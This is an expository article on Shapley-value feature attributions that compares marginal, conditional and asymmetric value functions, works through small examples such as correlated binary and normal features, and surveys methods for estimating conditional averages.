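# Restricting Shapley explanations to the region where the data lie

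## How a Shapley explanation is computed and which inputs it uses

A Shapley explanation divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. For example, a model might predict a person's salary from age, schooling and occupation, and its prediction for one person might be well above the average. The explanation gives each of the three features a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Any such division is called a feature attribution. The Shapley version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Most people encounter it today through SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and that is now a widely used software package.

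The Shapley formula requires a model's output when only some of the features are known, which most models cannot supply. The usual remedy is to fill in the missing values from other people's records. The resulting record can describe a retired child or someone who left high school before being born, two examples from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The model's output for such a record still goes into the explanation.

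Several research groups have proposed ways to keep the calculation on or near real data. Nearly all of these methods change one part of the standard calculation, the rule for filling in unknown values.

### Coalitions and the formula

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the case to explain, $f$ the model and $N$ the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features treated as known. The term comes from game theory, where the features would be players. A value function $v$ assigns each coalition a number meant to represent the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Thus $v(N) = f(x)$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is usually the model's average prediction.

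Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and record how far $v$ moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets $S$ that contain one other feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other features.

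Four properties make the formula attractive. Efficiency means that the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which holds because the changes in $v$ as features are added in any single order sum to this difference. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits. Finally, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero credit.

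Shapley proved that no other formula has all four. The survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketches the argument. For any group of features $T$, consider the game that pays 1 when a coalition contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never matter, so they get zero. Those inside are interchangeable and share a total of 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, and linearity settles the rest. (If $v(\emptyset)$ is some other number, subtract it first; no step changes.)

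The theorem is about the value function $v$, but a user cares about the model $f$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that a model can have a property that its value function lacks, and that researchers have built many different value functions from the same model. Each value function yields a unique set of Shapley values, and these sets can differ greatly.

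### Filling in the unknown features

The simplest rule picks one reference input $b$, the baseline, and takes every unknown feature from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The baseline might be all zeros, or the average case. The choice matters a great deal, even for a model as small as one that Sarpong and Commey use, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Against the baseline $(0,0)$ each feature gets 1/2, since neither raises the output without the other. Against $(1,0)$ the feature $x_1$ gets nothing and $x_2$ gets everything, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

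The marginal value function replaces the single baseline with the whole dataset:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $X$ is a case drawn at random. In practice the software holds a background dataset, overwrites the known features in every row with the values from $x$, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. The unknown features come jointly, from the same row. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) puts it in defining the rule, their dependence on one another survives and only their tie to the known features is lost. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the result as an average of baseline Shapley values, with the baseline drawn at random from the data.

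Under this rule, zero credit for unused features carries over from $v$ to $f$, because overwriting a feature the model ignores changes no output. Symmetry does not always carry over. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$ with independent features that each equal 1 or 2, and let $x_1$ equal 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ with probability $q$. At the input $(2,2)$ the credits are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ when $p \neq q$ even though the model and input are both symmetric. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, do not, arguing that the value further from its own average moved the prediction more. That seems right, since the credits divide the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.

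Janzing and colleagues also gave the marginal rule a causal interpretation. In Judea Pearl's notation, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$ rather than observing them at those values. The interventional value function is the expected output after such a setting, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. Changing the number in the age field does not change the income field, so the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, and the interventional average equals the marginal one. This equality requires only that setting the inputs in $S$ does not change the distribution of the others.

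The marginal average is no longer the right one when a feature is set in the real world. If exercise lowers blood pressure, then making someone exercise also changes the distribution of the blood-pressure feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) mentions a version of the interventional value function that accounts for such effects among the real features.

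SHAP first used the marginal rule as an approximation. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional value function, which averages only over cases that share the known values. Such averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features are independent, which makes the conditional average equal to the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues later argued that the marginal average is the correct quantity, not just an approximation. The current documentation for SHAP's tree-model explainer cites them. The explainer uses the interventional approach by default when the user supplies background data, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

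With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions. Only the empty one and the full one use unaltered cases, and each of the others splices $x$ with other rows. With ten features, that means 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions use spliced cases. These cases are plausible if the features are independent, but otherwise many are strange and some are impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the third feature is built as the product of the first two, $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ drawn from normal distributions. To find $v(\{1,2\})$, the program keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws a third value from another row, and that value will almost never equal $x_1 x_2$.

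### Two features that are always equal

A small example shows how much can hang on such inputs. Two binary features are always equal: both 0 or both 1, each with probability 1/2. Janzing and colleagues use this distribution with the model $f = x_1$. Leaving part of the model open is more instructive. Let

$$f(0,0)=0,\quad f(1,1)=1,\quad f(1,0)=a,\quad f(0,1)=b.$$

Nobody will ever observe $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so no test set bears on $a$ or $b$. Now explain the prediction at $(1,1)$ with the marginal value function. An unknown feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so

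$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12,\quad v(\{1\})=\tfrac{1+a}{2},\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac{1+b}{2},\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

If $x_1$ comes first, it moves $v$ from $1/2$ to $(1+a)/2$, a step of $a/2$. If it comes after $x_2$, it moves $v$ from $(1+b)/2$ to 1, a step of $(1-b)/2$. The average of the two steps, and the matching calculation for $x_2$, give

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1+b-a}{4}.$$

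The credits add up to 1/2 whatever $a$ and $b$ may be, as efficiency requires. How they split depends on $a-b$ and on nothing else. Four models that agree on every case in the data:

| Model | a | b | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $10x_2 - 9x_1$ | −9 | 10 | −4.5 | 5 |

If the outputs are probabilities, $a$ and $b$ must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the last row. Even so, $x_1$ can receive any share of the credit, from none to all.

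The last row follows a general recipe from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. When the data obey an exact constraint, here $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, adding any multiple of the constraint to the model leaves its outputs on the data unchanged. A model can therefore match the true relationship on every possible case, with zero training and test error, and still have Shapley values that, as Taufiq and colleagues stress, are far from those of the true relationship.

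$a$ and $b$ are still real outputs that anyone with access to the model can query. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend the marginal rule for cases where the interest is in the particular model, such as when a bank's algorithm has just refused someone a loan. But there is no evidence that $a$ and $b$ reflect something the model learned. The freedom can also be abused. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020, as Taufiq and colleagues report, that a biased model can be made to look harmless under marginal SHAP.

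### Why trained models are unreliable on such inputs

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, argue that even well-trained flexible models don't predict sensibly on inputs far from the training data, because they have to extrapolate. They mainly study permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. They also discuss partial dependence plots, which set one feature to a fixed value in every row and average the predictions. That average is the marginal value function for a coalition of one feature, so their argument applies directly to Shapley values.

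The paper's first version, Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), already contains the simulations. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all have weight 1, and feature 9 has weight 1.2. When all the features are independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models rank them correctly. When features 1 and 2 are strongly correlated (a parameter of 0.9) without changing the weights, the forests and networks rank those two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, while the linear models still rank the features correctly.

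A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again strongly correlated, so the data lie in a band along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling one column scatters points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no data. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training cases that fall into the same box as the query, and if the box extends into an empty corner, those cases come from the band. They resemble the query in $x_1$ in some trees and in $x_2$ in others. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner depends on $x_2$, which has no influence on the real outcome. Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that their predictions differed more from one another farther from the band.

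So the problem requires both a flexible model and dependent features. The linear models behaved well here, but the true function was itself linear and the features were not perfectly correlated. If two features are exactly equal, the data don't determine even a linear model, since $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_2 - 9x_1$ are all linear and take the same values.

Hooker and Mentch measured importance rankings, while Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values themselves, on 10,000 synthetic cases with twenty features. In 99% of the cases, all twenty features are noisy readings of a single hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. Marginal Shapley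 values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. They failed because splicing two ordinary cases with opposite bits produces an outlier, so the detector was reacting to outliers that the explanation procedure had created. Someone who asks why a case was flagged presumably wants to hear about the five features that broke the pattern, although a defender of marginal values could object that "correct" here refers to the process behind the data rather than to how the forest works.

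### Support, density and region

An input can be "off the data" because it lies outside the distribution's support, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce, or because it lies where the density is very low. Density measures how thickly cases lie around an input. In the binary example, the support is just $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the line between possible and impossible inputs is sharp. Real data rarely have such a clear boundary. If two features follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the support is the entire plane and every splice lies within it, yet the density at $(2,-2)$ is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times lower than at $(2,2)$. Density is often the more useful criterion for a trained model, because a realistic training sample lacks extremely unlikely inputs as well as impossible ones.

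A region $Z$ is a set of inputs to which the analyst limits model evaluations, often all inputs whose density is above some threshold. Density varies by degree, so the analyst has to choose where to set the cutoff. The region therefore depends on the analyst's choice, unlike the support and density, which are properties of the data. Papers in this field use "data manifold" loosely to mean either the support or its dense part, and a guarantee for one need not hold for the other.

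### What should stay stable

People who ask for a stable explanation may want quite different things. One is stability under small changes to the input. If two loan applicants differ by a dollar of income and get nearly the same prediction, their explanations should be nearly the same too. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) cites an earlier finding that tiny changes to an image can substantially alter its attributions without changing the prediction.

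Ideally, an explanation would also change only slightly when the model changes slightly and the applicant stays the same. Whether it does depends on what counts as a slight change to the model. In the binary example, if $a$ and $b$ change by at most 0.01, neither credit changes by more than 0.005. But applying this bound requires comparing the two models at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, inputs that never occur.

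Retraining is a bigger problem for the explanation, because people normally check only that the retrained model predicts about as well as the old one on real cases. The four models in the table are identical by that measure, but their marginal explanations share only their sum. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, treat this as a defect of marginal explanations wherever firms retrain their models periodically. They worked at Discover Financial Services, a US lender, and US rules require a lender that declines a credit application to send the applicant a notice explaining which attributes counted against them. After a routine retraining, an applicant who is refused again could be given a different reason.

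## Averaging over cases that share the known feature values

The marginal rule produces impossible records because it draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. If a file lists someone as retired, the rule still draws an age from the whole population, including children. One remedy is to draw the age only from other retired people. The model then receives only records that the data distribution can produce, so retraining it to treat retired children differently can no longer change anyone's explanation.

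Averaging over cases that share the known feature values gives credit to features that the model ignores. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that is a mistake or what an explanation should do.

### The definition and the reason for it

The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

With unlimited data, one would collect every case that matches $x$ on the features in $S$, run the model on those cases unaltered, and average the outputs. The empty and full coalitions keep the values they had under the marginal rule, so the credits have the same sum but are split differently among the features.

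Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by averaging predictions over cases that share the known feature values, but then used the marginal average as an approximation. For a linear model, the marginal average equals a single prediction with each unknown feature set to its mean. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to compute the original average without assuming that the features are independent.

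The conditional value function defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output over the cases that match $x$ on the features in $S$. The argument for this definition is that $v(S)$ should be a good guess at $f(x)$ by someone who knows only those features. If that person guesses $c$, the expected squared error is the variance of the model's output among the matching cases, plus the squared distance between $c$ and their average output. The choice of $c$ doesn't affect the variance, so the best guess is the average.

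Frye and colleagues later called the resulting credits "on-manifold" Shapley values and extended the calculation to data with many features, such as images. The conditional averages are hard to estimate because an explanation with $d$ features can require up to $2^d$ of them, but they can be calculated exactly in small examples.

### Two examples with exact answers

Take again the two binary features that are always equal, with outputs $a$ and $b$ at the two impossible inputs. At $(1,1)$, knowing either feature settles the other, so

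$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12,\quad v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The first feature added raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The model $10x_2-9x_1$, whose marginal credits were −4.5 and 5, now has the same explanation as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. More generally, Frye and colleagues state that two models have identical conditional Shapley values if they agree wherever there are data, because the calculation evaluates them only there.

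The second example has no impossible inputs. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, and let $f = x_1$. Among cases with $X_2 = x_2$, the average of $X_1$ is $r x_2$. Hence

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=r x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12 x_1+\tfrac12(x_1-r x_2)=x_1-\frac{r x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12 r x_2+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

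The marginal rule would give a credit of $x_1$ to the feature that the model uses and 0 to the one it ignores. With $r=0.85$ and the input $(1,2)$, the conditional rule gives them 0.15 and 0.85 respectively.

This odd result comes from averaging over the two orders in which the feature values can be learned. If we learn $x_2=2$ first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1.7. Learning $x_1=1$ then lowers it by 0.7, because the output is 1 rather than the expected 1.7. In the other order, $x_1$ raises the output by 1 and $x_2$ changes nothing. The credit for $x_1$ is the average of −0.7 and 1, which is 0.15. At $(0.5, 1.5)$, its credit is about −0.14, even though $x_1$ is above its mean and the model's output is just $x_1$.

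The conditional average of a sum of models is the sum of their conditional averages, so the same formulas cover any linear model of two correlated normal features. Chen and colleagues study $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where the marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $r$, their conditional credits are $2+r/2$ and $3-r/2$. Both approach 2.5 as $r$ approaches 1, and the credit of $x_1$ stays at 1.

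### Frye and colleagues' experiments

Frye and colleagues tested whether a model's dependence on a sensitive feature can be hidden. They trained a neural network on the records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The network was right 85% of the time, in a dataset where 76% of people belong to one class. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when a person's recorded sex was switched and the other fields stayed the same.

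The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data and had the same test accuracy. Its marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for the two networks.

In the binary example, let $x_1$ be sex and $x_2$ a job that everyone of one sex holds and nobody of the other does. Replacing a model that outputs $x_1$ with one that outputs $x_2$ changes no predictions on real data, but it lowers the marginal credit for sex from 1/2 to 0. The conditional credit for sex is 1/4 for both models. In the census data, entries such as "husband" in the relationship field can substitute for sex as $x_2$ does here.

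If a classifier's probabilities match the true ones, the conditional average for $S$ is the true probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$. The credits then measure how informative each feature is about the outcome itself. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, using a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. The forest was right 82.2% of the time. Because there were only ten binary features, the researchers could average over real respondents who matched on the known answers.

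They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values for the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional values of the single original forest. The path-dependent version of SHAP's tree method, which Kumar and colleagues classify as conditional, roughly tracked the marginal values instead.

Shapley values for the probability of the correct class, averaged over a labelled dataset, should show how much of the model's accuracy each feature accounts for. Frye and colleagues found that marginal values can fail at this, using a constructed dataset with two binary features, which can be thought of as disease severity and treatment intensity, and death as the outcome. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, those given more treatment die slightly less often. A decision tree learned the pattern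 exactly. Its marginal value for treatment was negative, as if the feature hurt accuracy, because splicing gave too much weight to rare combinations such as intensive treatment of mild disease.

The conditional value was positive, which correctly indicates that treatment helps to predict death, but this would be a very bad reason to withhold treatment. A neural network that sorted abalone, a kind of sea snail, into younger and older animals showed the same contrast. Its eight features include four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated, and one of them had a large negative marginal value.

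Conditional values also had a far lower error rate than marginal values at every noise level in the outlier-detection test, which marginal values had often failed. Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves and could sample the conditional distributions directly, so estimation error did not affect the results.

For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, conditional explanations showed the pen strokes clearly, while marginal ones spread weaker credit over the whole digit area. This last comparison is weaker evidence, since an explanation that makes visual sense to a person may not reflect how the network works.

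### Credit for features the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues think that the approach rests on a confusion between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause drives $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and an outcome depends on all three. Observing a high $X_1$ suggests that the common cause is high, and so that $X_2$ and $X_3$ are high too. The average outcome among such cases therefore mixes the effect of $X_1$ with theirs. Setting $X_1$ by hand leaves $X_2$ and $X_3$ unchanged. They argue that an explanation should report the effect of setting each input, since a program's inputs cause its output. Their counterexample is $f=x_1$ with the two equal binary features, where $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the program never uses it.

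Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The fitting procedure gave seven of the ten features a weight of zero, but conditional Shapley values still credited those seven.

They also give a small example in which credit moves the wrong way. Let $f=100x+y$, and let the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ be equally likely. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x=1$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the credit for $y$ falls from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only together with $x=1$, so knowing that $y=0$ implies a high output. Someone reading the two explanations would conclude that the model penalises $y$.

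Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula does not reliably show what the model depends on, because models with different formulas can give the same output on every real case. On their view, conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in each feature.

This reply works for the binary example. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only on the two impossible inputs, so the model's behaviour on real cases gives no reason to credit one feature over the other. An equal split reflects this fairly.

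That argument does not work for the normal example, where the data cover enough ground to show that the model ignores $x_2$. If $x_1$ stays at 1 while $x_2$ moves from 0.5 to 1.5, the output stays at 1, and with a correlation of 0.85 both endpoints are ordinary cases. The support is the whole plane, so no other continuous function agrees with $x_1$ everywhere on it. Averaging over cases that share the known feature values still gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.85.

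The argument from guessing that Aas and colleagues make still applies to both examples. Someone who knows only that $x_2=2$ should guess an output of 1.7, with an expected squared error of about 0.28. The marginal rule gives 0, with an error of about 3.17. Zero is therefore wrong as a measure of how much $x_2$ reveals about the output, but it is right for the question Janzing and colleagues ask, which is what would happen to the output if someone changed $x_2$.

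Simulations have not settled whether marginal or conditional values are better, because each side took the values it favored as the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct credit for a feature with weight $\alpha_j$. Marginal values came closer to it than conditional values did, both on simulated normal data and on smartphone motion data. But that expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so this result was almost guaranteed. Aas and colleagues instead took exact conditional values as the truth, so it is equally unsurprising that, with three correlated normal features and a linear model, standard SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

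The choice can matter a lot in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, after sorting the features into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method and lowered it most under standard SHAP.

The choice matters most clearly in audits for discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that obeys a rule against using a certain feature. An auditor who sees conditional credit for that feature could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. Kumar and colleagues describe the opposite position, which they trace to 2018 work by Adler and others, that an audit should catch proxies, such as a lender's use of neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

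Both worries are legitimate, and they concern different rules. The marginal value of zero in the census experiment is the relevant fact if the law forbids reading the field for sex, but it is dangerously reassuring if the law forbids decisions that track sex. Even then, conditional credit shows only that sex carries information about the output, not whether the model relies on a proxy with no other use or on something like working hours that happens to differ between men and women. Chen and colleagues add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

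### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional values according to whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and offer an experiment in support of each.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. They note that this follows from the arithmetic of a linear model, where a feature's marginal credit is exactly the change in output from setting it to its mean. The experiment therefore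 confirms what marginal values measure but offers little guidance on what an applicant should do, because a real person who raises their income will usually change other entries in the file as well.

To test how well Shapley values identify relationships in the data, researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random as the true causes and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because genes that the lasso had dropped could still get credit.

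But Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well with marginal Shapley values. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than to change the explanation method.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to the model as well as the data. It splits each credit into a direct effect and an indirect one that runs through dependent features. In the normal example, the whole 0.85 for $x_2$ is indirect. Reporting the two parts separately would make readers much less likely to mistake $x_2$ for an input that the model uses. The paper still recommends marginal values for an explanation in court and conditional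 ones for a hospital.

The slogan is accurate for the correlated normal features, where crediting $x_2$ with 0.85 describes the data and crediting it with 0 describes the model. For the equal binary features, "true to the model" has no clear meaning unless we specify whether the model includes its outputs at impossible inputs. If it does, −4.5 and 5 are faithful credits for $10x_2-9x_1$. If it includes only its outputs at possible inputs, the conditional credits are as faithful as any.

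Recent papers differ on whether to use marginal or conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values in R and Python, calls marginal values misleading when features depend strongly on one another. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values but allows either. Sarpong and Commey consider marginal values natural for debugging and conditional values natural for measuring predictive importance, and they ask every paper to state which it computes.

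In a study for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a third variant the clearest, one that draws each unknown feature separately. This variant breaks even the dependence among unknown features that the marginal rule preserves, and it produces the most unrealistic inputs of the three. Clarity is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is right.

### Which features to list, and in what order

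When a feature the model ignores can earn credit, the analyst has to decide which features to include in the explanation. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, its marginal credit was zero, but it received conditional credit and the other four features became relatively less important.

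Kumar and colleagues show that adding even a perfect copy of a feature can shift credit between the others. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let the model multiply them. At $(1,1)$, each gets a credit of 3/8. If a third feature $C$ that always equals $B$ is also listed, the credit for $A$ rises to 5/12, although the model and its predictions have not changed. $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each, so together they get less than $B$ did alone. If $B$ is a sensitive feature and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, two auditors could report different figures for the same model because only one of them listed $C$.

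Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint that conditional credits are not linear in the model also arises only because their example changes the list of features. They explain $y^2$ with only $y$ listed, $x$ with only $x$ listed, and the sum $y^2+x$ with both, and the credits do not add up. If both features are listed every time, linearity holds. At the input they use, each feature then gets about 11.25 for $y^2$, 2 for $x$ and 13.25 for the sum.

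One way to handle redundant features is to treat them asymmetrically. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If $B$ causes $C$ and fixes its value, $C$ receives zero credit and the other credits return to 3/8.

In the calculation on the census data, age, sex, race and native country came before all other features. Sex received fairly little credit under the ordinary conditional calculation but the most of any feature under this one, because it predicts later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

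A simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows how much the three approaches can differ on the same problem. The gene feature $G$ and a feature $D$ depend on each other, and there are two other features, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Each approach divides the same total, the 88% of the variation in the outcome that the model explains.

| Rule | Gene feature $G$ | Feature $D$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
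|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 11% | 66% | 11% | 0% |
| Conditional | 25% | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| Asymmetric | 48% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

The gene feature accounts for an eighth of the explained variation under the marginal rule and more than half under the asymmetric one. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the analyst's causal assumptions as a significant limitation. In the normal example, the asymmetric credits at $(1,2)$ are 1 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but −0.7 and 1.7 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot determine from the data alone which pair to report.

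Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to all of these rules. When $X_1$ causes $X_2$, conditioning on $X_2$ changes the distribution of $X_1$, so the effect receives credit that belongs to its cause. The marginal rule errs in the other direction because it ignores the influence of $X_1$ through $X_2$. Always placing the cause first gives it no credit for what it adds once its effect is known. Their method assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of to the features, so the analyst must supply the whole diagram.

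## Estimating conditional averages from a finite dataset

The conditional value function averages the model's output over cases that share the known feature values, but real datasets rarely contain enough such cases. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and twenty features, each an independent coin flip. On average, about 312 rows will match a given case on five features, but only 0.3 will match it on fifteen. With continuous features such as weight or blood pressure, a single known value may rule out every other row.

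An explanation needs many conditional averages, 254 for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods for estimating them into two groups. Some estimate how the unknown features vary given the known ones, draw samples and run the model on them. Others train a second model to predict the original model's output directly from the known features.

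### Exact matching

Sundararajan and Najmi describe exact matching as a procedure that starts with all the rows and, as each feature of $x$ is revealed, deletes the rows with a different value for that feature. The average output over the remaining rows is the estimate of $v(S)$.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how estimating conditional averages from a finite dataset can go wrong. Three features follow independent standard normal distributions, and the model is $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, which does not depend on $x_3$. At $(3,-3,10)$ the model's output is 60, and its average output is 0. Since the features are independent, the true conditional credits are 30 for $x_1$, 30 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$.

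Now suppose the dataset contains this case and no other row shares any of its three values. Whichever feature comes first, only this one row survives the deletion, so $v$ jumps from 0 to 60 at once and the other two features add nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 20. With $d$ features, each would get

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\emptyset)}{d},$$

whatever the model does with them.

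Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would make the credits of all ten features identical. They tried counting a row as a match if it lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of $x$ on each known feature. This helped, but the credits changed with the tolerance, which they found no clear way to choose.

### Sampling the unknown features

Aas and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with weights. Their method measures each training case's distance from $x$ on the known features, adjusting for the features' scales and correlations. Closer cases get larger weights, and the method keeps the most heavily weighted ones until they make up, say, 95% of the total weight. It then combines each neighbour's unknown features with the known values of $x$, runs the model on each combination and takes the weighted average of the outputs. If the weights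 fall too slowly with distance, every case counts as a neighbour and the method becomes the marginal rule, while weights that fall too fast leave too few cases to average, a problem that worsens as the number of known features grows.

The Gaussian method avoids the search for neighbours by assuming that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The analyst estimates the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the data. Given the known values, the unknown features are then also normal. Their average moves away from $\mu_{\bar S}$ in proportion to how far the known values lie from their own means:

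$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + W\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad\text{where}\qquad W = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $W$ holds the coefficients of a linear regression of the unknown features on the known ones, and the analyst can calculate the covariance from $\Sigma$ in a similar way. For two standard normal features with correlation $r$, $W$ is just $r$, which gives the $r x_2$ of the earlier example.

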